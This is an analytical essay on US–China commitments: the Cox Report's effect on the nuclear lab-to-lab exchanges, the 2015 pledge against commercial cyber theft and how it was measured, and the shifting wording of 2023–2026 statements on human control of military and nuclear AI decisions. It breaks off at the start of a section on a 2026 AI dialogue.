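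Some of the Cox Report's conclusions became public in January 1999, and in February the Chinese began to withdraw from the exchanges. The Northwest Institute, which had agreed to consider seismic work, said it would have to wait for a better time. The Institute of Atomic Energy postponed a visit by American officials. Sha Zukang, China's senior arms control diplomat, cancelled his part in a meeting at Sandia because he thought the presence of a Chinese official at a weapons laboratory would inflame passions further.

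The best-known accusations came after these cancellations. On 6 March *The New York Times* reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. In December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information. They never charged him with espionage, and the indictment did not accuse him of passing anything to China, but a judge agreed to hold him in solitary confinement without bail. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him. The newspaper admitted that month that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker still regards Lee's security violations, which concerned computer files, as egregious.

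### What the report said about the exchanges

The most serious charge in the public version, released on 25 May 1999, was that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads. The passage on the laboratory exchanges, which Di Capua quotes at length, made a more limited claim. It said senior managers from the Chinese academy had visited American laboratories "to acquire information and collect intelligence", and that such visits helped China identify and approach weapons scientists outside official meetings. It also said that Chinese scientists had misled the Americans about their aims, and that Washington had never properly weighed the risks of the exchanges against the benefits. The passage didn't identify any secret that China had obtained through the exchanges.

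But the opening summary of the nuclear chapter, as reproduced in RRojas Databank's *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, attributed the thefts to a Chinese collection programme that included espionage, the study of open publications and "extensive interactions with scientists" from the weapons laboratories. A reader of the summary alone could reasonably conclude that the exchanges had helped China steal warhead designs. Di Capua wrote that the report described the exchanges as a pipeline for secrets, which fits the summary better than the passage he was quoting.

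The Cox Report added to the confusion by using "lab-to-lab" both for the programme of the 1990s and for earlier contacts that had no fixed agenda. In the early 1980s, for example, a former director of Los Alamos toured China's nuclear test site and took rock samples home for his old colleagues to analyse. The report also made little distinction between weapons laboratories and ordinary physics. In a note on the theft of warhead designs, it cited a Chinese newspaper story about the premier meeting a joint committee on high-energy physics. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who attended that meeting, wrote that it dealt with the funding of basic research in China.

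### The Stanford reply and the committee's side

In a December 1999 assessment, Johnston and colleagues argued that the Cox Report offered no evidence of a leak through the exchanges and ignored both the controls on them and the American interests they served. Di Capua went further, saying the discussions had never come close to information that could help China's weapons programme. He was in a good position to know, but he was also defending the work of his own laboratory, Livermore. Michael May, who edited the assessment, was a former director of Livermore. The assessment also acknowledged that some of the grounds for the committee's conclusions might still be classified.

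Nicholas Rostow, of Cox's office, replied to the assessment in *The "Panofsky" Critique and the Cox Committee Report*, which the Project on Defense Alternatives lists alongside it. Cox had already insisted that the committee "reported only facts". Norm Dicks, its senior Democrat, had voted for the report but said it had a "worst-case" flavour.

The committee's stronger argument was that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits. In April 1999 a panel under David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, reviewed the intelligence agencies' study of the damage. It agreed that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, though it thought China had probably used this to inform its own designs rather than to copy American ones. The panel was more cautious than the committee but agreed that the laboratory contacts needed assessing. It asked for a separate assessment and thought the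 contacts might have value for safety and nonproliferation.

### How far the security concern was justified

Scientists can leak secrets in conversation. Peter Lee, an American physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, admitted in 1997 that on a visit in January 1985 he had given Chinese scientists classified information about using lasers to simulate nuclear explosions. He also admitted concealing lectures he gave in China in May 1997 on radar that could track submarines. He gave the radar information at a Beijing institute of the academy that took part in the exchanges. His lawyer said he had wanted to help his hosts and improve his own reputation. The first disclosure came nine years before the exchange programme began, and the Congressional Research Service does not connect the second with the programme. But a scientist who wanted to impress his hosts could have done the same on an approved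 visit.

The academy's interests also went well beyond safety. Hu Side, its former director, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related matters, and that it cared more about basic science. While Hecker was visiting in October 1994, the academy carried out a nuclear test, without his knowledge, to develop a new generation of warheads. The test did not break any promise, because the exchanges placed no limit on China's arsenal.

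Americans also used the contacts to learn about China. Three of the five Americans who visited the Chinese test site in 1990 had links to intelligence work, and Hecker says their hosts knew this. The visits by themselves were poor evidence of China's intentions, as a signature on a hotline agreement would be.

Outsiders could not check whether anything had leaked, because the counterintelligence records were closed to the public. Even the Jeremiah panel could not determine how much China had gained from espionage, meetings with foreign scientists, publications or its own research. The subjects of the exchanges are more reassuring than the lack of proven leaks, because a method of counting stored uranium reveals little about how to design a warhead. The same consideration applies to choosing subjects for talks on AI safety.

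The same concern persists. The Washington Times (2025) reported that congressional investigators had found about 4,350 research papers from the previous two years that had Energy Department support and involved Chinese institutes. That figure measures contact, not how much sensitive knowledge changed hands.

### Few public defenders

Discretion made the programme easier to run but left few people able to defend it in public. *The Washington Post* had described its origins in 1995, so it was not secret, but most of its findings went to officials through meetings and embassy cables. In mid-1998 Prindle listed two conference presentations and two studies, and wrote that the programme needed more ways to share its findings. Charles Curtis, its strongest supporter at the Energy Department, had left the year before. Di Capua's detailed public defence, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical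 exchange program* (1999), appeared in September, seven months after the Chinese began to withdraw.

Earlier publicity might have helped, because legislators who already knew that the Beijing demonstration was about alarms and accounting could have weighed that against the phrase "extensive interactions". But it might also have brought the attack sooner, before there was a demonstration to point to. Research on secrecy is a better guide to that trade-off than this one case.

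The accusation also blocked attempts to restart the exchanges. In 2004 Hu told Hecker that the academy wanted to resume work with the American laboratories. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research, first wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, the American official in charge of the laboratories, could get his colleagues in the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial", because of what the Cox Report had implied. According to Hu, many Chinese people had also believed the report, and the country's weapons pioneers felt humiliated when even friends and relatives thought they had relied on stolen designs.

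Without the letter, cooperation resumed mainly with China's civilian institutes. The two countries held another demonstration near Beijing in 2005 and improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material before the 2008 Olympics. Hecker's Chinese counterparts had instructions not to use the term "lab-to-lab". Hecker thinks the work made China's civilian sites considerably safer, but he doesn't know how many of the improvements reached the weapons complex, because the Americans had lost their direct contact with it.

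## The 2015 American–Chinese commitment on commercial cyber theft

At the White House on 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that their governments would not hack to steal business secrets to help companies compete. The promise did not cover other kinds of spying. Nine days earlier Obama had called such theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. In 2018 one American agency claimed that China had broken the promise, while another would say only that it was monitoring the matter. People disagreed partly because the evidence about China's conduct is incomplete and partly because they understood the promise differently.

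### What would count as a breach

The operative wording is in the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The commitment applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

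An act breaks this promise only if the thief uses a computer network, takes intellectual property or business information, has a government's knowing support, and intends to help companies compete. The promise doesn't cover an engineer who carries blueprints out of a factory in his bag, or a criminal gang that works without its government's knowledge. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama said he completely understood. The wording doesn't specify whose companies are protected, so a theft from a German firm could break the promise too.

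The condition about purpose excludes the most cyber theft from the promise. An intelligence service that steals the design of a fighter jet to learn how to shoot it down keeps the promise, even if it takes the design from a private manufacturer. In the summer of 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the records of federal employees, disclosed that hackers had copied background-check files on 21.5 million people. American officials suspected China. Such files can help an intelligence service identify foreign agents or find people to recruit, but they are of little use to a company trying to sell more goods. China could therefore have stolen them a week after making the promise without breaking it.

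The Americans also had reason to leave ordinary espionage out, because a wider ban would have bound their own intelligence agencies. Obama claimed only that his government did not carry out economic espionage "for commercial gain".

The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations. Ministers would review the answers twice a year, and a hotline would deal with disputes about them. But nobody had the job of deciding whether a theft had broken the promise. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, naval officers could look at film of a disputed manoeuvre, but proof that a theft had a commercial purpose would usually depend on what happened to the data afterwards, inside a Chinese ministry or company that American investigators could not enter.

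### How the promise grew in the telling

Xi left out the condition about purpose when he described the commitment at the news conference. The transcript in the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) shows that he said through an interpreter that the governments would not engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties", without mentioning commercial advantage. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was more careful. Item 48 of its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) matches the American wording, so the two governments' readouts (their own published summaries of the meeting) agreed on the main point.

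Newspapers shortened the promise further. In *Xi, Obama take aim at cybertheft*, Wu and Zhang (2015) reported in China Daily that both sides had agreed "not to conduct or support cybertheft". The headline of *Obama, Xi agree* (2015), in the Philippines' Inquirer, made the same claim, although the article's first sentence limited the promise to business secrets. Jackson's (2015) USA Today report, *Obama, Xi vow cooperation on climate, cyber issues*, was also brief but accurately described the promise as a vow not to engage in "economic cyber espionage".

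Specialists also overstated the commitment. *Xi Jinping's Visit to Washington*, an expert comment from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), said the presidents had committed not to target critical infrastructure in peacetime. The fact sheet contains no such commitment, but it does welcome a United Nations experts' report that recommended restraint of that kind, which may be where the idea came from. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, by Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, listed the terms correctly for members of Congress, but its title could describe a truce covering all hacking.

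### The 2016 measurements

The best-known figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of operating in China or supporting Chinese state interests. It identified 262 compromises (successful remote entries into a victim's network) between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these, 182 affected American organisations, and the rest affected organisations in 25 other countries.

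The monthly number of active compromises began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye published the monthly values only as a graph. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported a 90% fall over two years, and Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016) reported no more than ten attacks a month in 2016. The steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, according to NDTV's version of the Reuters story. FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged a lull to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.

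Thirteen of the groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In its ten examples, FireEye did not report seeing any trade secrets leave a victim's network after the agreement. At an American technology company, one group gathered files on navigation software, probably to send them out. At a European consulting company, another prepared to remove files about technology used in American military projects. FireEye acknowledged that data such as navigation technology could serve military or commercial ends, and that analysts often can't tell which without seeing how the thief uses it.

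CIO's *FireEye*, a news story about the study, described the commitment as a promise not to conduct cyber espionage against corporations. It concluded that groups based in China had very likely continued to do so, though perhaps not always on the government's orders. The intrusion at the European consulting company would breach the promise as the story described it, but probably not as it was actually worded, if the thieves wanted the files for military reasons. The story also gives the impression that all 262 compromises took place after the agreement, although FireEye had collected them over more than three years.

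FireEye's figures come from its customers, investigations and monitoring, so they omit groups that hid well or attacked other companies. The count for the last months before publication is probably too low, because intrusions can go on for a long time before anyone finds them. One of FireEye's examples lasted from August 2015 to March 2016. A fall as large as 90% is probably at least partly real, but some of it could reflect better concealment.

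### Other reasons for the fall

Several things that might have reduced Chinese hacking happened within three years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | Mandiant, a security company that FireEye later bought, publicly blames a Chinese army unit for years of corporate theft |
| May 2014 | American prosecutors charge five officers from that unit |
| Mid-2014 | The number of compromises begins to fall |
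| April 2015 | Obama authorises sanctions against hackers who steal trade secrets |
| Summer 2015 | Compromises fall fastest, and the press reports that Washington is preparing sanctions on Chinese companies |
| 25 September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the promise |
| 31 December 2015 | China reorganises its armed forces and puts cyber operations under a new Strategic Support Force |

The promise can't have caused a decline that began more than a year earlier. It might have contributed to the drop in the summer of 2015, because officials were already working on the terms before Xi arrived. But the threat of sanctions was also most immediate then, and Beijing may have agreed because of it. Obama kept up the pressure when he announced the deal, asking "are words followed by actions?" and saying sanctions could apply to past thefts as well as future ones. Inquirer's *Obama issues new China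 sanctions threat over cybertheft* (2015) treated that threat as the main news. To isolate the agreement's effect, a researcher would need to know what China would have done under the same threat without an agreement.

Xi's reorganisation also makes the agreement's effect harder to judge. His campaign against corruption targeted officials who used state resources for their own purposes, and FireEye expected it to curb unauthorised hacking. An army hacker who stole designs for a company on the side would have had a reason to stop regardless of what Xi had promised Obama.

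FireEye's experts attributed the decline in Chinese hacking to more than one cause. In Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*, analyst Jordan Berry credited "a confluence of events." Kevin Mandia, the chief executive, pointed to the indictments and to embarrassment over the 2013 report. He may be right, but he had founded the company that published the report, which gave him a reason to credit it.

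If the promise caused the decline, commercial theft should have fallen much more than spying for security purposes, whereas the reorganisation might have reduced both for a time. FireEye's graph combines the two, and separating them would require guessing the thieves' motives. The behaviour of individual groups doesn't settle the question either. One group kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another apparently stopped targeting American organisations and turned to Taiwan, India and Japan. A single order from Beijing would probably have produced a more uniform change, but FireEye doubted that all 72 groups took orders from Beijing.

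### Renewed theft and the American charges

In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative claimed that China had violated the promise. The claim was part of an investigation under Section 301, a trade law that lets the United States impose tariffs in response to unfair practices. The State Department was more cautious. *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018) reported in July that the department was still monitoring China's adherence to the commitment and might seek further dialogue.

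The trade office repeated its accusation in November. According to Softpedia's *Chinese failed to fix unfair practices behind trade conflict*, the office found that China's continued support for hacking groups had given China access to trade secrets, technical data and internal business communications. The office also said the thefts had become more frequent and sophisticated since March. It had an interest in these findings, because its investigation helped to justify tariffs on Chinese goods. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to lose by hacking American companies than it had in 2015.

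The criminal cases are more specific, but not all of them are relevant to the promise. In October 2018 the Justice Department charged Chinese intelligence officers and hackers with stealing designs for an airliner engine. The theft had a plausible commercial purpose, since China was trying to build its own airliners. But the hacking in the indictment ended in May 2015, four months before the promise, so it can't be evidence of a breach.

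An indictment in December 2018 was more relevant. Prosecutors accused two men who worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, of stealing from technology companies in a campaign that continued into 2018. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the activity violated China's commitment. If the charges were accurate, some of it probably did. But prosecutors also accused the men of taking personal data on more than 100,000 US Navy personnel, which is ordinary espionage that the commitment didn't cover. Both men were in China, so prosecutors were unlikely to prove any of this at trial.

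In May 2024 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) repeated the complaint, reporting that China had "even become more aggressive" in trying to acquire foreign technology, particularly through hacking.

### Success, change of method or failure

The verdict on the 2015 commitment depends heavily on scope. Suppose, using invented numbers, that hackers working for the Chinese government broke into 100 networks in the year before the promise and 50 in the year after.

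| Purpose of the intrusion | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing business secrets for Chinese companies | 45 | 5 |
| Stealing military secrets from private contractors | 25 | 20 |
| Spying on government offices | 30 | 25 |

An observer who goes by the promise's wording counts five breaches in the second year, a fall of 89%. Someone who thinks it banned all spying on companies counts 25, a fall of 64%. Someone who remembers it as a general truce counts 50, a fall of only half. People often judge an old promise by what they remember, and the shortened versions of this promise were easier to remember.

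Even the first observer could call the promise a failure, since five thefts still violate a ban. But an American company that had been losing designs every year might reasonably call it a success.

The evidence best supports the view that the promise coincided with a temporary improvement. Intrusions were much rarer in 2016 than in 2014, and commercial theft probably fell too, but the American findings of 2018 suggest that the theft had resumed, if it ever stopped. How much of the improvement was due to the promise is unknown.

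Some evidence also suggests that China kept stealing but changed its methods. In 2016, FireEye described the threat as smaller but more focused. The officers charged in 2014 belonged to the army, while the 2018 cases involved the Ministry of State Security, which could mean that Beijing had moved the work to hackers who were harder to catch. But the engine case suggests that the ministry's hackers were already stealing commercial designs before 2015. Some of the apparent move may only reflect which hackers American prosecutors identified first.

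A government that only wanted to delay sanctions until after a state visit would have made the same promise, so anyone who took it as proof that Beijing had given up economic espionage was reading too much into it from the start.

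## American–Chinese statements on human control of nuclear and military decisions, 2023–2026

The 2015 promise on hacking had an agreed text, which speakers and newspapers then shortened. American and Chinese leaders have also discussed a promise to keep people, rather than software, in charge of weapons, but an agreed text is harder to find. In November 2023 a newspaper predicted a sweeping ban, but the two presidents announced only talks. A year later in Lima, the governments published a single sentence about nuclear weapons. After a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American treasury secretary went on television and described a far wider agreement, but neither government had published its text by the end of that month.

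### The ban that newspapers expected in 2023

On 11 November 2023, four days before President Joe Biden met Xi near San Francisco, the South China Morning Post reported that the two were about to pledge to ban AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. The Hong Kong newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and other outlets repeated the story.

The presidents announced no such ban. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between the two governments. China listed the new dialogue among the meeting's results, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. The newspaper's sources may have been describing a proposal that officials had discussed and dropped, or one that somebody hoped for.

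Wherever the prediction of a ban came from, it changed how readers saw the result. Without it, they could have seen the agreement to talk as modest progress, but readers who expected a ban would have wondered which president had refused to sign it.

The predicted ban was also much harder to agree on than the headline suggested. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated that January, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't prohibit any class of autonomous weapon. At United Nations talks in 2018, China had supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them very narrowly. Among other conditions, a weapon had to be impossible for people to stop once it was running. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so China could have signed a ban on those terms and kept nearly every drone it was likely to build.

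### One sentence from Lima

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes the White House's statement that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official account of the meeting contained the same commitment. *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide on nuclear weapon* quotes the White House's looser statement about other military uses of AI, that the two leaders had stressed the need to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

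The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them. It doesn't cover earlier steps, such as detecting an attack, judging whether the warning is real and listing possible responses. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A government could replace an officer in Petrov's role with software and still comply with the sentence, as long as a person gave the final order.

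In September 2024, a summit on military AI in Seoul, which involved nearly 100 countries, had already adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that covered those earlier steps. AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes the blueprint's call for "human control and involvement for all actions" critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons, which would include informing the people who decide. China attended the summit but didn't sign the blueprint.

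The Blueprint dealt with military AI in general, and China could have objected to almost any part of it, so its refusal in Seoul revealed little about its position on nuclear weapons. AFP's headline nevertheless made this look like a refusal to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) had a similar title. Two months later, China accepted the narrower sentence in Lima, which suggests that it had not been objecting to human control over a launch.

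Coverage of the Lima meeting slightly broadened the sentence's meaning. Reuters' headline referred to human control of "nuclear weapons", though its first paragraph correctly limited this to decisions about their use. The headline of RBC-Ukraine's *Biden and Xi agree* said that the weapons themselves must remain under human control. Taken literally, that would also cover the use of AI to guide a missile in flight or schedule its maintenance. Few readers are likely to have read it that way, and the articles quoted the original sentence, so the headlines probably did little harm.

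### A useful norm or a restatement of practice

Supporters of the Lima sentence can point out that Beijing would discuss little else about nuclear weapons. In July 2024 China had suspended arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. China also consistently rejects three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) explains. In Lima the two presidents made their first joint commitment about AI and nuclear weapons.

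Critics reply that neither government gave anything up. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. China's leaders keep tight central control of their nuclear arsenal and had shown no wish to hand that control to a computer. A hostile government could therefore endorse the sentence as easily as a cooperative one.

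The critics also say that nobody can check whether a government is complying. A satellite can photograph missile silos, but it can't show whether a launch order came from a general or a program. Even if an inspector could read the software, engineers could change it after he left. Inspections also wouldn't solve a harder problem. Suppose a president has a few minutes to respond to a reported attack and a computer recommends launching. If he approves because he has no time to question the recommendation, a human has made the decision, but it is doubtful how much control he had.

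The critics have the facts right, but their first objection overlooks that a promise to continue an existing practice can be useful if the practice might otherwise change. China's might, because the Pentagon's annual reports on its military say that China is moving towards being able to launch missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Launching on warning leaves people much less time to interpret the warning, which makes automation more attractive. A Chinese official who opposed automating the decision could now cite a commitment that Xi had endorsed. This would restrain Beijing only a little, because a government that broke the promise secretly would face no penalty until somebody found out.

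So the sentence is probably worth having as a norm, though it is poor evidence of intent and leaves out the steps where software is most likely to be used. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), an expert comment published before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, argued that the presidents could make progress by telling each other how they saw the risk of AI causing a nuclear escalation. Such talks could cover false warnings as well as the final order to use nuclear weapons, and wouldn't require China to discuss the size of its arsenal.

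### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

President Donald Trump met Xi for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports an interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the next day to the American business channel CNBC. He called AI "SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added in the same sentence that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

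The first half of Bessent's sentence covers any military decision by an AI system, while the second covers only major actions. Taken at face value, the first half makes the second almost unnecessary. Later in the interview he used a third version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That covers only the start of an operation, so software could run everything afterward.

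Bessent was much clearer about what the agreement left out than about what it covered. He said it had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories still had to stay ahead of China's. In a longer version of the same Reuters story, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described his approach to China as "a very realistic point of view". Nobody who heard the whole interview had good reason to think he was announcing a truce in the AI race.

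Trump's own remarks did not mention the armed forces. On the day of the meeting, he told NBC that he and Xi agreed it was good to have at least minimal limits on superintelligence. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, HK01, 2026). On 20 November he told reporters at the White House, "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details of what they would be or when the governments would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He also spoke to Fox News about "moderate regulations for safety purposes", which sounds more like rules for companies than limits on weapons.

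No White House text appears to exist. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The White House had not replied to The Epoch Times' request for comment when the newspaper published *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). The closest thing to an official text is an X post by Rapid Response 47, a White House account, quoting Bessent's sentence from the interview.

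The governments were able to put other things in writing that week. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, published a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date.

### What Beijing published

The Chinese government had not publicly confirmed Bessent's version by the end of November. In the state news agency's report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, gives the same account in English, and neither report mentions military decisions.

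The agency also presents the remark as Xi's own view rather than something the two men agreed on. A separate paragraph describes what they did agree on, mainly an action plan for the wider relationship, and doesn't mention AI.

Xi's remark also repeated an earlier one. At the September summit in Washington, he called for humans to keep control of AI technology, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). The call appears in a passage about exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits and preventing its misuse. His similar words in Shenzhen are therefore weak evidence that he had just accepted a limit on weapons.

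The Chinese report of the Shenzhen meeting uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence in Xi's remarks and a separate term for "super intelligence" in Trump's. The two terms mean the same thing in Washington, but a lawyer in Beijing could argue that a promise about super intelligence applies only to systems far more capable than any that armies now use.

Beijing's silence doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, a Taiwanese report, lists him among those who accompanied Trump to the talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* points out that the Chinese account also did not address the American restrictions on chip exports, which Washington had tightened three days earlier. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described and preferred not to publish it.

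It is more likely, though, that the presidents had a short, friendly exchange about keeping humans in control, and that Bessent supplied the military wording when he described it. Trump said that they hadn't discussed definitions, and it would be hard to agree on "major military actions" without defining the term. UDN's list of those present includes foreign, finance and trade officials from both governments but no defence minister or military officer. If officials had negotiated a sentence in advance, both governments could have published it, as they did in Lima.

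### How the reports changed the verb

Bessent said only that humans should be "involved". This is a weak requirement, which an officer watching a screen would meet, and perhaps also one who switched the system on that morning. Several news organisations used stronger words. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, reported that the presidents had agreed on the importance of humans "making the final military decisions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), from an Indian news site, changed "involved" to "control" in its headline. Its short article was more careful, quoting Bessent and the Chinese news agency one after the other so that readers could compare them.

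*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), a headline on the technology site TechRadar, was broader than the page's summary, which referred only to "major military AI decisions". Another version of the title mentioned only major strikes and added that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

VOA quoted Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation in Washington, who warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless somebody defined which decisions must stay with people. VOA also attributed this more detailed position to Trump and Xi, but that is hard to reconcile with Trump's remark about definitions.

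In 2015, reporters who shortened the promise on hacking could have checked their wording against a White House fact sheet. After Shenzhen, reporters had only Bessent's spoken sentence, which contained two different limits, so even a careful editor had to choose between them.

### The versions compared

| Date | Decision or weapon covered | Verb | Who said it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2023 | Autonomous weapons, and control and deployment of nuclear warheads | "Ban" | Unnamed sources | Press report |
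| 15 November 2023 | Risks of advanced AI | "Address", through talks | White House | Written |
| 16 November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Maintain" human control | Both governments | Written |
| 16 November 2024 | Military AI in general | "Develop" prudently and responsibly | White House | Written |
| 24 September 2026 | AI technology in general | Keep under human control | Xi | Chinese written summary of his remarks |
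| 19 November 2026 | AI in general | "Ensure" human control | Xi | Chinese written summary of his remarks |
| 20 November 2026 | Any military decision that AI makes | Humans "involved" | Bessent | Spoken |
| 20 November 2026 | Major military actions | AI not "autonomous" | Bessent | Spoken |
| 20 November 2026 | The launch of a major military operation | A human "involved" | Bessent | Spoken |
| 20 November 2026 | Not specified | "Do" joint guardrails | Trump | Spoken |

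### What each version would permit

Three hypothetical cases show how much the wording matters. In the first, a computer detects incoming missiles and launches nuclear weapons in response without human approval. In the second, a commander sends a drone to patrol an area for six hours, and it selects and destroys a radar station by itself. In the third, software on a military network detects an intruder and disables the server the intruder is using in another country, all within a second.

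| Version | Automatic nuclear launch | Drone that picks its target | Automatic cyber defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima sentence on nuclear weapons | Ruled out | Not covered | Not covered |
| Bessent, "any military decisions" | Ruled out | Depends on "involved" | Depends on "involved" |
| Bessent, "major military actions" | Ruled out | Allowed, unless the strike is major | Allowed, unless the response is major |
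| Xi, AI "under human control" | Probably ruled out | Probably allowed if people can stop it | Probably allowed if people can stop it |

All four versions rule out an automatic launch, at least on a natural reading, but none clearly rules out a launch that a president approves because of a false computer warning of incoming missiles.

The drone is harder to judge. The commander chose the area and the kind of target, so in one sense he was involved in the strike. If "involved" means that a person must approve each target, the strike violates the first half of Bessent's sentence. That reading would be much stricter than current American practice. The Phalanx gun on many American warships, for example, can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor might be too slow. Under the second half of the sentence, the strike is acceptable unless destroying one radar counts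 as major, which could depend on whether the two countries were already at war.

The strict reading of "involved" works worst for cyber defence. If software makes 10,000 decisions a day to block or disable a connection, and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each one, he would need almost 28 hours to approve a single day's decisions. No government is likely to accept such a requirement, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts cyber systems.

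A limit on "major" actions is more practical, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as major. In the third case, disabling the intruder's server looks like a minor step. But if the server also carried data for the other country's missile warning system, that country's government might think a nuclear attack had begun. The software couldn't have detected this second use, and the officer who switched it on probably couldn't have known about it either.

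In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones. If the command deploys drones that choose their own targets, a Chinese official could quote the first half of Bessent's sentence to accuse Washington of breaking its word, and an American official could quote the second half to deny it. A senator could make the same accusation about Chinese drones, although Beijing has never publicly accepted either half.

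## The American–Chinese AI dialogue and incident channel of 2026

Two months before Bessent described the Shenzhen talks on television, the American and Chinese governments published terms for a dialogue on AI and an incident channel. An incident channel is an agreed line through which one party warns another of a serious AI accident or unauthorised action. The terms were three sentences long, and the two official versions were nearly identical. Commentators still disagreed about whether the governments had set up the equivalent of a Cold War hotline or hardly agreed on anything.

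### The Geneva talks of May 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to them. They issued no joint statement, so the public record consists of a separate readout from each government. The American one called the discussion candid and constructive, and said American officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese one called it in-depth, professional and constructive, and said Chinese officials had objected firmly to American restrictions on China's AI industry and had argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI.

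Neither readout mentioned the other side's complaint. Someone who read only the Chinese version could think the meeting had largely been about American restrictions. American officials had said beforehand that their technology policies were not open to negotiation, so Beijing probably raised the restrictions for the record. The two presidents still agreed on the Lima sentence about nuclear weapons six months later, but their governments held no second round of the AI talks before Biden left office.

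### Slow progress before the September summit

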